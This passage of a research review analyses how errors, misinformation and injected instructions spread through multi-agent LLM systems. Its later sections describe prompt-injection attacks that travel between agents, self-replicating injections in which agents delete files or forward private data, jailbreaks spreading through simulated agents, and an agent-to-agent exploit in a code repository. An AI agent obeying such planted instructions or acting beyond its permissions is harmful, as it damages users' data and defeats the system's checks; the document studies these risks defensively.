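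Researchers have rarely compared these options directly. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate among LLM agents and found that the field had settled by convention on fully connected graphs and voting.

### Hierarchies with a faulty subordinate

An early and influential comparison by Huang and colleagues favoured hierarchies. They planted one faulty agent at a time in six systems with three kinds of structure, and tested the systems on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. The losses below are in points on a 100-point scale, averaged over both models and both ways of planting faults.

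| Structure | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (MAD, AgentVerse) | A debater; a solver | A judge; a critic | 5.5 |
| Flat (CAMEL, SPP) | An assistant; a programmer | A user agent; an assistant | 10.5 |
| Linear (MetaGPT, Self-collaboration) | A programmer in both | A tester in both | 23.7 |

The linear systems lost the most even though both ended with a tester, so placing a reviewer after the faulty agent was not enough. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several agents' answers to the same task. If so, the advantage comes partly from having a second answer to compare, and a chain with two programmers might gain some of it too. The faulty agent in the hierarchies was always a subordinate, so these results measure how well a sound judge or critic filters errors. They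 don't show what happens when the judge itself is faulty.

A follow-up test with four GPT-3.5 agents compared a star with a complete (fully connected) graph on 50 trick arithmetic questions. Without faults, the star answered 18 correctly and the complete graph 14. With a rewritten agent profile, the scores fell to 15 and 10, and with errors inserted into messages, they fell to 14 and 8. The star kept more of its accuracy but lost only one or two fewer correct answers than the complete graph. Huang and colleagues credit the star's single leader with limiting the damage, which suggests the faulty agent was a worker.

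They also added a second faulty agent to AgentVerse, alongside the faulty solver, and used the same 50 questions. With errors inserted into messages, the system answered 10 correctly when only the solver was faulty, 7 when the solver and critic were faulty, and 6 when the solver and planner were faulty. With rewritten profiles, the scores were 8, 7 and 1, so the gap between critic and planner was six questions instead of one. The planner did more harm than the critic even though the critic gives AgentVerse's final output. A planner sets the direction for the other agents' work, so its role seems to have mattered more here than its distance from the output.

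Hierarchies again lost the fewest points in smaller tests with newer models, but their losses were sometimes large. With Llama-3.1-70B and errors inserted into messages, hierarchies lost 20.5 points, linear systems 35.1 and flat systems 40.2, so linear systems were no longer the weakest. On the mathematics task, the reasoning model o1-mini lost 4 or 18 points in a hierarchy, depending on how the fault was planted, and up to 64 in a linear system.

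### What do the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure?

Later evidence for central coordination comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system on six benchmarks, using nine models that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a centralised system, an orchestrator directs the other agents and combines their findings. In an independent system, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs. They report that independent systems amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised systems by a factor of 4.4.

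These numbers are easy to misread as ratios of wrong answers. Single agents failed more than half of the tasks on average, so even a system that failed every task would less than double the errors. Kim and colleagues in fact define two amplification factors. The task-level factor is the ratio of failure rates,

A = (1 − P of the multi-agent system) / (1 − P of the single agent),

where P is the share of tasks solved. The trace-level factor measures how much extra computational work arises from failures of coordination between agents. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the tokens in the records of each run. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, and the paper puts the task-level factors at only about 1.1 to 1.3.

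The reported success rates make it possible to calculate the task-level factor for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Single agent's failure rate | Factor, independent | Factor, centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 65% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Web browsing | 68% | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Office tasks | 37% | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 43% | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| Fixing software | 48% | 1.16 | 1.03 |
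| Command-line tasks | 66% | 0.99 | 1.10 |

The centralised systems made fewer errors than the independent ones on five of the six benchmarks, but the difference was far less than fourfold. The centralised systems clearly beat the single agent only in financial analysis, where agents could investigate separate parts of a question in parallel. On the planning benchmark, which needs a strict sequence of steps, both kinds of system made many more errors than one agent. The results in the last two rows are less certain than the others because Kim and colleagues tested each combination of model and system on only 20 tasks there.

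Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between 17.2 and 4.4 to the orchestrator catching errors before they reach the output. The experiment does not isolate that step, because an orchestrator also divides up the work and directs later rounds. The trace-level factor also did not predict performance once they accounted for other measures of coordination (p = 0.66). They suggest that differences in efficiency and overhead explain performance better than error propagation does.

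The factor of 17.2 is also not evidence against majority voting, because the independent system's final step did not vote or compare answers and so could not filter out wrong ones.

### A reviewer needs the original problem

Tests of reviewers give clearer results when researchers vary what the reviewer can see. Bu and colleagues added an inspector agent to their four-stage mathematics pipeline. The inspector saw either only the other agents' work (blind) or the original problem as well (grounded). The table shows accuracy on the same 120 problems, with and without a planted fault at the first stage.

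| Model | Fault, no inspector | Fault, blind inspector | Fault, grounded inspector | No fault, no inspector | No fault, blind inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 21% | 21% | 82% | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 20% | 78% | 67% | 69% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 78% | 83% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 6% | 42% | 20% | 7% |

The grounded inspector's advantage over the blind one ranged from 36 to 61 percentage points. On the two Qwen models, the blind inspector changed no answer in the faulty pipeline from wrong to right or right to wrong. On Phi-4 and Llama, it made pipelines with no planted fault perform worse. On Phi-4 it also gave no benefit in faulty runs, which makes it an extreme case of the risk described at the start of this section.

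The grounded inspector scores about as well as one direct call to the same model on these problems (83%, 82%, 78% and 52%, in the order of the table). The inspector may therefore succeed mostly by solving the problem again rather than by finding the mistake. That still protects the output, but a developer could get similar accuracy more cheaply with a single call, unless the pipeline has tools or permissions that the single call lacks.

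The other stages may also account for part of the advantage. Bu and colleagues label the matching fault-free run "k4", their notation for four re-grounded stages, which suggests that the three ordinary stages after the fault also received the problem. In the earlier experiment, re-grounding those stages recovered much of the lost accuracy even without an inspector. If the inspector was added to that setup, it contributed only 20 to 22 points on the first three models and 5 on Llama.

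These results help to explain why an inspector worked in an earlier study by Huang and colleagues. Rewriting a programmer agent's profile had cut the Self-collaboration system's accuracy from 76% to 43%. Adding an inspector that intercepted and corrected every message restored it to 74%. Instructing all agents to challenge the messages they received restored it to 71%, and combining the two methods restored it to 75%, recovering 96% of the loss. As Bu and colleagues point out, the inspector's prompt included the chat history, so it was already grounded in the task. The experiment therefore could not separate the effect of adding a reviewer from the effect of showing it the task.

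However, a reviewer with access to the task may still not check the work carefully. If it reads claims about the work alongside the work, it can end up checking only the claims. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an agent noticed a bug in a program but approved the same code once a comment claimed that the bug had been corrected. All six systems could be misled in this way.

#### Grounded and blind aggregators

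Bu and colleagues also compared grounded and blind aggregators with one, three and five replicas (parallel copies), and concluded that adding replicas was not a second remedy. With one replica, the blind aggregator kept 100%, 102% and 101% of fault-free accuracy on the first three models and 54% on Llama. The grounded aggregator kept 98%, 100% and 100% on the first three and 72% on Llama.

On three of the four models, the fault did no measurable harm even with a blind aggregator and a single replica. Extra replicas had no losses to repair on those models, so the test is weak evidence against redundancy in general. Llama is the only model on which letting the aggregator see the problem could have made much difference, and the grounded aggregator did better there. The inspector experiment is more informative because the fault caused large losses on three models, leaving the inspector much to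 recover.

### Does discussion remove a false premise?

Agents can also review one another by discussing their answers. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps when agents have read false information. Three copies of a model discussed a question for up to five turns, after one, two or all three had read a passage supporting a wrong answer. No agent had instructions to deceive. The experiments used Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, with questions on commonsense reasoning, factual knowledge and moral judgement.

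The main advance of the study by Becker and colleagues is its baseline, a majority vote among three separate answers from the same model, with the false passage given to as many of them as in the debate. Any difference between this vote and the debate should come mainly from the discussion. In an ordinary comparison with a single misinformed agent, the debate's measured benefit would include the effect of simply having two agents in the group that hadn't been given the false passage.

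With one misinformed agent, discussion was never detectably better than the separate vote. On the moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse with all three models, because the misinformed agent persuaded other agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, discussion usually helped, by up to 24 points when the debate ended in a vote. However, Llama did worse after discussion on the commonsense questions.

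Discussion did not remove the false premise, even where it helped. When all three agents had read the passage, the debate scored 16 to 45 points lower than a single agent that had not read it. In separate runs with five agents on the commonsense questions, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer finished with the right one. Correct majorities won mostly by outvoting the other agents. The losses are probably larger than typical misinformation would cause, because the debates used only passages that two LLM judges had confirmed as pointing to the wrong answer.

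The misinformed agents had more influence because they disagreed with the others more often, not because they were more persuasive. At the first turn, a misinformed agent differed from a given colleague in 50% to 93% of pairs, compared with 7% to 39% for uninformed agents. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a colleague, it adopted the colleague's answer no more often if that colleague was misinformed than if it was uninformed.

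#### The last speaker as judge

The speaking order, which stayed the same at every turn, also mattered. The misinformed agent's answer was adopted in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

Becker and colleagues ended some debates with a vote and others with "consensus", which in practice meant taking the last speaker's answer, so the judge had also taken part in the debate. When one agent was misinformed, voting beat consensus by 6 to 13 points on the moral questions for every model and on the commonsense questions for GPT-OSS. The difference came mainly from debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last and so made the decision. When all three agents were misinformed, consensus did about as well as voting or up to 9 points better. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a judge does better relative to a vote as its inputs get worse.

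#### A late verifier and an early warning

Becker and colleagues added a dedicated verifier to the debates, which listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy, and with two of the models it lowered accuracy on the moral questions by 7 and 8 points. Becker and colleagues attribute the failure to timing, because the agents had already stated their solutions when the verifier stepped in. The verifier also could not correct answers itself, unlike Huang and colleagues' inspector.

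A one-sentence warning in the prompt that the extra information might be unreliable worked better. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. When the passage was true, it did not detectably lower accuracy under voting. Such warnings evidently do not work in every setting, since Gong and colleagues found no detectable effect from labelling a message as unverified in their question-answering handoffs.

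A three-agent debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, while the separate vote used 900 to 4,800. If most agents are likely to be right, a developer can get the same protection with roughly a tenth of the tokens by having them vote without discussion.

### When does the last agent become a barrier?

An aggregator or reviewer can stop an error only if it has information that contradicts the error. In a vote, that information comes from the other agents' answers, and most of them must be correct. Voting kept some changed decisions out of the final result this way in the groups that Chataigner and colleagues studied. When most answers are wrong, the combining agent needs its own evidence, such as the original problem or the data sheet for the bus.

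External checks can help agents stop errors, as a test of the Self-collaboration system illustrates. The system runs its programs through an external compiler, which detects code that cannot run but not code that runs and does the wrong thing. When Huang and colleagues inserted errors that stopped the code from running, accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 75.6%. Errors that let the code run but made it do the wrong thing cut accuracy to 40.9%. The agents and the structure were the same in both cases, and the main difference was whether the compiler could expose the error.

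The agent must also be able to act on what it finds, by correcting the output or sending it back while others can still revise it, and it must do little damage when nothing is wrong. On Phi-4, Bu and colleagues' grounded inspector raised accuracy by 60 percentage points when the fault was present and lowered it by 1.7 points, or two problems out of 120, when it was absent. At those rates, the inspector raises average accuracy if more than about 3% of runs contain such a fault. The blind inspector would not raise average accuracy at any fault rate.

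## How does an injected instruction travel from one agent to the next?

Nobody designed the range researcher's incorrect figure of 420 kilometres to spread, but an attacker chooses an injection's wording, where an agent will find it and what it should achieve. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective real-world attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories.

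A mistake can start at any agent, but an injection usually enters through one that reads outside content, such as web pages, emails or documents. A wrong range gets passed on because the writer needs a range for the briefing. The writer doesn't need a stray instruction and would probably leave it out, so an attacker may have to ask for the instruction to be copied or make it look like part of the task. A mistake usually does harm through the final answer, while an injection can do harm as soon as it reaches an agent with a tool that can carry it out, even if the final answer is correct.

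An injection can also affect later agents that never receive its text. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, describe a compliance agent that obeys an instruction in a tool's response and sends an approval to the orchestrator, which forwards the approval without checking it. Later agents receive only an ordinary-looking approval, so a filter that searched their messages for suspicious instructions would find nothing.

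### From an agent that reads to an agent that acts

Suppose the three researchers in the bus pipeline can open web pages, and one of the six agents can publish on the town's website. An attacker who wants a false notice to appear there plants an instruction in a page that the range researcher will open. The range researcher follows the instruction 40% of the time, and each further agent on the path follows it half the time. The attacker's chance of success depends on which agent can publish.

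| Agent that can publish | Path from the web page | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Range researcher | Range researcher | 40% |
| Writer | Range researcher → writer | 20% |
| Reviewer | Range researcher → writer → reviewer | 10% |
| Planner | None | 0% |
| Planner, if the agents form a star | Range researcher → planner | 20% |

The first four rows have the same arrows, so every centrality score is the same in all four. To find the dangerous positions, a developer also has to know which agents read outside content and which have the privilege the attacker needs. The danger often lies in a path between these two kinds of agents. For example, when the reviewer can publish, every path from a researcher to the reviewer passes through the writer, even though the writer can neither browse the web nor publish.

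Re-grounding can shorten such a path. A reviewer that opens the manufacturer's web page may notice that the range is wrong, but it also becomes an entry point for injections. If the attacker can plant text on that page and the reviewer is as easily misled as the range researcher, the attack's chance of success rises from 10% to at least 40%. Showing the reviewer the town's original request adds this risk only if the attacker can alter the request.

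### Text that asks to be copied

An injected instruction can spread by telling each agent to repeat it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes attacks in which a compromised agent passes the instruction to other agents and coordinates them. Some agents retrieve private data and hand it to agents that can run code, which then send it to the attacker, so no single agent needs both the data and the means to send it out.

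Lee and Tiwari simulated societies of agents and found that the number of infected agents followed a logistic curve. It rose slowly at first, then faster as more agents passed on the injected text, and levelled off when few uninfected agents remained. Simple contagion in a well-mixed group produces the same curve. Lee and Tiwari also found that GPT-4o was not inherently safer than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

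*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an image instead of text. It reported that one image could jailbreak a million simulated agents, making them ignore their safety rules, and that the infection grew exponentially. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* describes another early experiment, with email assistants that consult stored messages when writing replies. One assistant stored a malicious email and used it to write a reply, which carried private data and the infection into the next recipient's store.

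#### OpenAI's finding in 2026

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models were vulnerable to self-replicating injections. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that GPT-Red, an automated system that searches for attacks on OpenAI's models, discovered the injections on June 27. They made an agent carry out the attacker's task and copy the injection into its own output.

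- In an email task, the agent's reply carried the injection to the recipient.
- In a file task, the agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file.
- In a task on the workplace chat service Slack, a series of messages led the agent away from the user's request, and it sent messages and reposted the injection.

The vulnerable agents ran on research versions of the small model GPT-5.4-mini in the first two examples and on GPT-5.5 in the third. The examples all took place in simulated tools, and OpenAI saw no effect outside them.

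According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), GPT-Red found the injections during adversarial training, in which a model practises against attacks. OpenAI had made copying an explicit goal of these attacks. The finding therefore shows that a deliberate search can produce self-replicating text, but gives little indication of how often attackers would succeed. OpenAI called this a new type of attack, although the 2024 experiments had already used self-copying prompts.

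Each of OpenAI's examples shows one agent copying the injection, not a chain of agents passing it on. Whether a chain would grow depends on how many agents read each copy. If m agents read each copy and each one copies it again with probability β, the number of infected agents grows at first only if

mβ > 1.

A reply to one recipient has at most one reader, so an injection that spreads only through such replies cannot grow. In a file that ten agents read, it grows if, on average, more than one of them copies it to a similar file.

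Files, email and chat can also connect agents in ways that a developer may not have drawn in the communication graph. If the range researcher and the reviewer use the same folder, a file the researcher saves can enter the reviewer's context without passing through the writer. If the range researcher can send email, an injection can reach agents that belong to other organisations.

### Which agents are easiest to mislead?

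Paul and Nandy compared 14 entry routes in a system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator coordinated five other agents, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. They tried 50 planted texts per route and counted an attack as successful if the targeted agent acted outside its permitted scope.

| Kind of route | Targeted agents | Success by route | Average |
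|---|---|---|---|
| User input (3 routes) | Orchestrator | 16–22% | 19% |
| Tool outputs (4 routes) | Mostly the retrieval, code and analysis agents | 38–48% | 43% |
| Messages between agents (4 routes) | Any agent, or the orchestrator | 26–36% | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination (3 routes) | Orchestrator | 24–32% | 28% |

Paul and Nandy call the orchestrator the most vulnerable agent because eight of the 14 attack routes target it. But those eight routes succeeded 24% of the time on average, compared with 43% for the three routes aimed solely at one of the agents that read outside content (retrieval, code or analysis).

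These rates probably overstate how often the attacks would succeed against current models. The tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024, and Paul and Nandy report the most vulnerable model's result for each route. They had also refined the planted texts against the system's safeguards. They argue, plausibly, that successful attacks on the orchestrator do the most damage, but the success rates measure only the targeted agent's behaviour, not the final output.

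An attacker outside the system may need several of these steps in a row. Some routes between agents start from an already compromised agent, so their success rates don't include the difficulty of compromising it. If the steps were independent, an injection through a tool output would get past the first agent and one more in 0.43 × 0.31 = 13% of attempts. Adding the orchestrator as a third step would reduce this to 4%.

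The agents' chances of being misled are probably not independent, though. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a prompt that worked well on one agent was likely to work well on others. If the same text tends to mislead every agent on the path, adding agents protects the last one less than multiplying their individual chances would suggest.

The same paper found limits to spreading. In a group chat of agents, attempts to extract a secret succeeded in 0% to 40% of cases, depending on the prompt and the setting. In one case, an agent revealed the secret but the other two did not repeat it, which would count as low coverage even though a single disclosure can be enough to expose it.

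#### Early and late entry within one agent

Even within a single agent, whether planted text succeeds can depend on when it arrives. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested a GPT-4o-mini agent that called a series of tools. Planted text succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when it appeared in the first tool's output, 4 when it appeared in the second's, 2 in the third's, and none in the fourth's or fifth's.

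Errors in a chain show the opposite pattern, with late errors more likely to reach the output. This may be because an early injection can still influence the agent's remaining actions, while a late one may arrive when the work is nearly finished. The paper treats only the first three calls as part of the agent's normal sequence, so the agent may often have stopped before it read the injected text at the fourth or fifth call. The exact rates are also uncertain because each position had 20 trials.

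### How far do attacks travel in a ten-agent pipeline?

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, traced attacks through a larger system. An orchestrator and a planner gave work to two researchers, an analyst and a coder. A reviewer and a critic checked the results, and a summariser and a validator prepared the final answer. The pipeline ran on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5, and was 80% accurate without an attack. They report 20 tasks per condition, but their total of 1,080 attack runs is more consistent with 30.

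| Attack | Criterion for success | Success rate across models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in retrieved content | It crosses at least two handoffs and no agent flags it | 61–72% |
| False plan or review verdict | The orchestrator accepts it without verification | 79–83% |
| False signal that the task is complete | The system follows less than half of the plan | 81–86% |
| Impostor in place of an agent | Later agents accept and forward its output | 76–78% |

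The attacks can't be ranked by these rates because each attack has a different criterion for success. Bappy and colleagues call retrieved content the most effective route. It had the lowest success rates but caused the largest loss of accuracy, so they may be right if effectiveness means making the final output fail. The impostor attack reduced accuracy less, which they attribute to the review agents partially filtering it.

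Instructions in retrieved content and false plans or verdicts travelled through four to six handoffs. The pipeline seldom recovered once an attack had succeeded. For every model, recovery rates were below 10% for retrieved-content and false-completion attacks, and the highest rate for any attack was 22%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under an impostor attack. The reviewer checked compliance with the plan and the critic checked consistency and confidence, so a consistent and confidently worded falsehood could pass both checks, much as wrong answers passed Bu and colleagues' blind inspector.

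The false completion signal travelled fewer than two handoffs because it stopped the system from calling later agents. The harm was that those agents' work never got done. Counting infected agents would understate this attack, which disrupted the plan in more than four out of five runs. The attack works through an agent that directs the others. In the bus pipeline, a planner that stopped early could prevent all the research, whereas a price researcher that stopped early would leave one gap in the briefing.

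All three models that Bappy and colleagues tested were vulnerable in their pipeline, but this does not show that the choice of model is unimportant. They conclude that vulnerability depends on the pipeline's architecture and not on the model, mainly because attack success varied less between models than between attacks. But they tested only one architecture, so the differences between attacks cannot show what would have happened in another. Their formula for the chance of success has no term for the model, but it depends on which messages the agents send, and the model writes those messages.

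### A comment that could start a more powerful agent

*I'll Just Call You*, by a researcher at the security company Pillar Security (Lisichkin, 2026), describes a weakness involving only two agents in the public repository where Google develops a toolkit for building AI agents. One agent sorted code contributions from the public and could read, label and comment on them. The other had stronger permissions and was supposed to respond only to trusted project members.

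The sorting agent posted through an account that the repository treated as a trusted member's, so its comments could start the second agent. An outsider could therefore do harm by submitting text that misled the sorting agent into posting a comment. AI Village, which hosted a poster on the case at the DEF CON security conference, published an abstract that describes the sorting agent's weakness as "almost boring" at first glance, because all the agent did was comment.

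The intended design had no link from the sorting agent to the more powerful one. An attacker who knows the communication graph can plan a route through it, including links the designers overlooked.

Lisichkin demonstrated an injected instruction passing from one agent to the next in a replica of the project, not in Google's live repository. However, another researcher had already made the live sorting agent post text chosen by an attacker. In the replica, an attacker could use the second agent's access to alter comments and create a false record of approval. Google replied that a maintainer would still have had to merge any malicious code, so the attacker would also have needed to deceive a person. Google nevertheless strengthened the repository's protections.

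Lisichkin found a similar path between two newer agents, one that analysed public reports and one that wrote fixes. Google removed the affected workflows and noted that code would have gone through another internal review before entering the codebase. Pillar describes the original finding as the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system, but the report documents no attack that altered Google's code.

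The case supports looking for paths from agents that read to agents that act, since the injection entered through the weaker agent and the stronger one could have done the harm. It does not show that a particular position in the graph is dangerous in itself. If the sorting agent had posted the same comments on the same pages from an account without trusted status, the second agent should have ignored them under its access rule.

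## How much of the effect is due to position itself?

Moving a fault from one agent to another usually changes more than its place in the communication graph. In Xie and colleagues' star systems, for example, the supervisor had three times as many direct readers as a worker, but it also had authority over the workers.

Some of these differences are part of what "position" means. The arrows in the graph determine the number of readers and the distance to the output, and an experiment can vary these two properties one at a time to find out which matters. A developer can change an agent's role, authority or access to the source without moving any arrow, so a test of position has to hold these fixed.

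| What changes with position | Why it could matter | A design that holds it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Role and authority in the prompt | A supervisor's messages arrive as instructions, a worker's as reports | Give all agents the same prompt, or send the same text once as an instruction and once as a report |
| Number of recipients | A hub's error reaches every worker at once | Deliver the faulty message to the same number of agents wherever it starts |
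| Distance to the output | Each further agent may correct the error or drop it | Add a final agent that reads every other agent directly |
| Rounds left | A late error has less time to spread and less time to meet a correction | End each run the same number of rounds after the fault enters |
| What the next agent can see | An agent with the source or with other opinions can check the message | Give every receiving agent the same source and the same number of other messages |

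In a one-way chain, an agent's distance to the output equals the number of steps left. A researcher can separate the two only by adding agents that pass messages on unchanged or by using a graph with loops.

Existing experiments roughly show how much some of these factors matter. The hub was 6 to 10 times as harmful as a worker in Xie and colleagues' systems, where the two had different jobs, but only 2.7 times as harmful in Abedini and colleagues' discussions, where all honest agents had the same basic prompt. The two studies used different errors and outcome measures, so the comparison only hints that authority adds to the hub's effect. In Passaro and colleagues' naming game, the number of links accounted for nearly all of the hubs' advantage. Re-grounding changed how much damage the same fault did at the same stage, so visibility matters even when position is fixed.

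The apparent source of a claim can also affect whether a model corrects it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which models saw identical wrong claims, presented either as their own earlier thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they came from an outside source. An agent that rereads its own error in a later round may therefore be less likely to correct it than another agent reading the same text.

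### Pausing a run and changing one message

A researcher can hold most of these factors fixed by pausing a run just before the fault, changing one message, and letting both the original and the changed run continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers need this kind of evidence for any claim that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. They found several methods that rerun agents from an intermediate point, but none came with a report of how closely a restored run matched the original.

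In their own test, they saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each with a fixed program instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence, and restoring it removed every difference.

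Part of the difference between two positions could therefore be due to luck with the tools. However, the final outcome was the same in all 24 states, so the test doesn't show that such luck would change a ranking. Researchers may also be unable to replay a run exactly if the model runs on a provider's servers. They would then have to repeat each version many times and compare averages.

### Separating the agent from the graph

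*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) tried to separate the agent's contribution to the spread of a disturbance from the graph's. It studied opinions about 56 human values, such as equality, wealth and national security, instead of factual errors. Each agent wrote a short text answering ten yes-or-no questions about a value, and an LLM judge scored how strongly the answers endorsed that value, from 0 to 10.

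To measure the agent's part, they showed one agent five earlier answers and pushed some of these towards an extreme. If x is the average score of the answers it reads and y is the score of its own answer, they fit the line

y = βx + c.

The slope β is the agent's susceptibility (unrelated to the adoption rate in the contagion model). If β = 0.5, the agent's answer moves by half a point when the average of the answers it reads moves by one point.

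For the whole system, they push one agent towards 0 or 10 and measure how far the output agents move:

system susceptibility = average change in the output agents' scores / planned change at the perturbed agent.

If an attempt to move an agent from 4 to 10 moves the only output agent from 4 to 4.6, system susceptibility is 0.6/6 = 0.1. The average across one set of 60 combinations of value, topology and position was also 0.1, but in a quarter of the combinations at least one output agent moved by more than 0.3 times the planned change.

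#### How position related to the effect

Liu and colleagues tested agents arranged in a chain, a tree, a star, a mesh and two layered graphs. Every agent ran Qwen3-8B. They report three patterns.

- The effect grew with reach, the share of output agents downstream of the perturbed one.
- Perturbing a central agent had more effect than perturbing one at the edge.
- The effect was smaller when the perturbed agent had a high in-degree, meaning that it read many other agents.

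The experiment does not separate reach from centrality, because a central agent usually also reaches more outputs. The pattern for in-degree depends on how the experiment introduced the disturbance, which was by adding slanted answers to the text that the chosen agent read. These competed with the answers from its ordinary sources, so an agent with many sources received a weaker disturbance. This suggests that such an agent is hard to sway through its input, but not that its own errors will spread less.

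The topologies had between 4 and 11 agents, so Liu and colleagues advise against ranking the topologies by their average effects and mainly compare positions within each one.

They also tested a simple formula that multiplies β by reach and divides by one plus the in-degree. Across 144 combinations of value, topology and position, it explained 12% of the variation in system susceptibility. The correlation was 0.67 in the mesh and 0.52 in the chain, but −0.23 in the star.

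The 12% figure is a poor estimate of how much of the effect is due to position. The formula includes β, so the 12% is not purely structural. The formula also ignores distance. In the bus pipeline, it would rank the planner first and the writer last, although the writer is only one step from the final output. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining 88% to interactions between the language models, but a better structural formula might explain some of it, and some must be noise.

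#### A chain that barely weakened the message

In a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues had a planner outline an opinion piece, a drafter write it and a reviser polish it. They told only the planner to hold a certain value strongly. When that value was "detachment" from worldly concerns, its endorsement on a scale from 1 to 7 was 7.00 in the outline and draft and 6.89 in the final text. Without the instruction, it was 3.00 at every stage. Endorsement of "national security" stayed at 7.00 throughout, compared with 4.00 without the instruction.

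The later agents' jobs probably explain much of this. The drafter had to write from the outline, and the reviser was not allowed to add new claims, so neither had a reason to remove the planner's view. A fact-checker in the reviser's position might have behaved differently. The test also planted the value only at the planner, so it cannot compare positions.

### Does the ranking depend on the model?

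Susceptibility differs considerably between models. Liu and colleagues measured an average β of 0.61 for Gemma3-27B, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B. These models are no longer current, but their differences show how a ranking of positions can change with the model.

Suppose every agent in the bus pipeline moves by β times the average movement of the agents it reads. If the planner moves by 1, each researcher moves by β, the writer by β² and the reviewer by β³. If only one researcher moves by 1, the average of the writer's three sources moves by 1/3, so the writer moves by β/3 and the reviewer by β²/3.

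| Agent that moves by 1 | Reviewer's movement, β = 0.61 | Reviewer's movement, β = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.23 | 0.033 |
| One researcher | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Writer | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The planner has more influence on the output than a single researcher if β is above 1/3, and less if it is below. With the more susceptible model, the planner's three routes to the writer more than make up for the extra step. With the less susceptible one, the extra step reduces the planner's influence slightly more than the additional routes increase it. The writer has the most influence in both cases. Position therefore doesn't account for a fixed share of the effect in this calculation, because each further step multiplies the effect by β.

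An experiment by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this. They perturbed all five agents in the first layer and followed the disturbance through later layers. It persisted for a value with a β of 0.98 and faded quickly for one with a β of 0.28. In the simple model, 94% of the initial disturbance would remain after three more layers at the higher β and 2% at the lower.

Rankings of topologies can also change with the model. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied attack prompts split across agents. Before they optimised the attack, the star, the chain and a third graph without loops were each the most vulnerable, or tied for most vulnerable, under at least one of three small models. Success rates were only 10% to 40%, and two of the three models had ties for first place, so the exact order under each model is uncertain. Still, the result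 is a reason not to rank topologies from tests of one model.

Other results varied less between models. Abedini and colleagues found that the hub was the most dangerous position in every model family they tested, and attack success differed little between models in Bappy and colleagues' ten-agent pipeline. Large structural differences, such as that between a hub and a worker, may have more consistent effects across models than small differences between two kinds of graph.

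### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs gives the most detailed picture of natural faults. For each run, an LLM annotator looked for the earliest fault whose effects carried through to the failure. In 71 runs, that fault first corrupted what they call task and knowledge state, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about a web page. In 11 it first corrupted messages or other shared coordination, in 10 the connection to a tool, in 2 the external environment and in 1 the model itself.

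| Kind of fault | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| Invented fact, result or check | 25 |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 |
| Faulty coordination between agents | 8 |
| Faulty connection to a tool | 7 |
| Defective task description | 4 |
| Fault in an external system | 1 |

Most experiments on position plant a false statement, which resembles an invented fact or a misread observation more than a wrong decision. A wrong decision may leave no false sentence for later agents to find. For example, if the bus planner leaves winter out of its plan, when batteries hold less charge, the briefing can be wrong even if every researcher's note is correct. A reviewer that checked each figure would miss the error.

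Natural faults also often occurred together. In 26 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault reached the failure, and in another 8, a fault in the surrounding software did. An experiment that plants one fault leaves out these combinations. They could change which position is most dangerous, for example if a fault makes the reviewer miss errors it would otherwise catch.

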